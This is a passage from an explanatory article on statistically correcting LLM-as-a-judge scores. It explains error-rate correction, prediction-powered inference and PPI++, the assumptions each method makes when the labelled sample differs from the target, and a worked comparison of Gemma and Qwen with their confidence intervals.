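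The human labels alone would do better here. People passed 120 of the 200 responses, which also gives 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67%. Lee and colleagues derived a condition for the corrected judge to beat human labels alone. If the two error rates are equal, the judge must be right at least 85% of the time to meet it, even with unlimited responses to grade. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval. The correction reduced the bias for all six models whose win rates they estimated on Chatbot Arena. The intervals contained the true win rate at least 95% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

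A five-point scale requires a table instead of two error rates. For each correct score, the table shows how often the judge gives each of the five scores. It has 20 independent entries, so estimating it takes many more labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, works directly with numerical scores. Suppose a judge's average score is 3.9 over 10,000 responses, and people's scores are 0.3 lower than the judge's on a labelled sample. The corrected average is 3.6. A refined version called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets:

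estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ · (judge's average on all other responses − judge's average on the labelled sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. PPI++ sets λ to minimize the variance, so a bad judge gets little weight. In the pass-rate example, it gives 60% again, with an interval of about 54% to 66%. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the 200 human labels alone and half as wide as the one from the error-rate correction. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) applies the idea to evaluating rankings.

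### When the labelled sample differs from the target

All of these corrections assume that something learned from the labelled sample also holds for the responses of interest:

| Method | What has to stay the same |
|---|---|
| Regression on the judge's output | The average human score for a given output |
| Conformal intervals | The distribution of the judge's errors |
| Error-rate correction | The judge's sensitivity and specificity |
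| Prediction-powered inference | The average gap between judge and human |

They also treat the human labels as correct, so a bias that people share with the judge remains.

Suppose the labelled sample in the pass-rate example came from a harder set, in which only 60 of the 200 responses were good. With the same error rates, the judge would pass 54 of the good responses and 56 of the 140 bad ones, or 55% of the sample. People passed 30%, so basic prediction-powered inference would subtract 25 points from the raw 70% and give 45%. PPI++ relies more on the labelled sample and would give about 35%. The error-rate correction would still give the right answer, 60%, because the sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason.

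Regression has a similar weakness. The LS variant mostly predicts scores close to the average of its training labels, so if a new model writes much better responses, LS will probably understate the improvement.

The error-rate correction fails when the judge's error rates depend on which model wrote the response. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this by comparing two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on maths and biology questions with known answers. Mistral Large was one of the judges. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

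| | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Error-rate correction, shared labels | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Error-rate correction, labels for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, labels for each model | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Correcting both models' scores with one set of error rates made the raw result worse and produced a confident result in the wrong direction. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is zero for guessing, was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. The formula divides by this quantity, so any mismatch in the error rates has a large effect when the quantity is small. In maths the two values were closer, at 0.52 and 0.40, and their difference was not statistically clear.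 The shared correction still showed a difference between two models that were practically tied.

PPI++ with separate labels was the most accurate method in maths and the only one to get the direction of the difference right in biology, although its interval there was too high to include the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals, and making weaker claims when these rates are low or differ between models.
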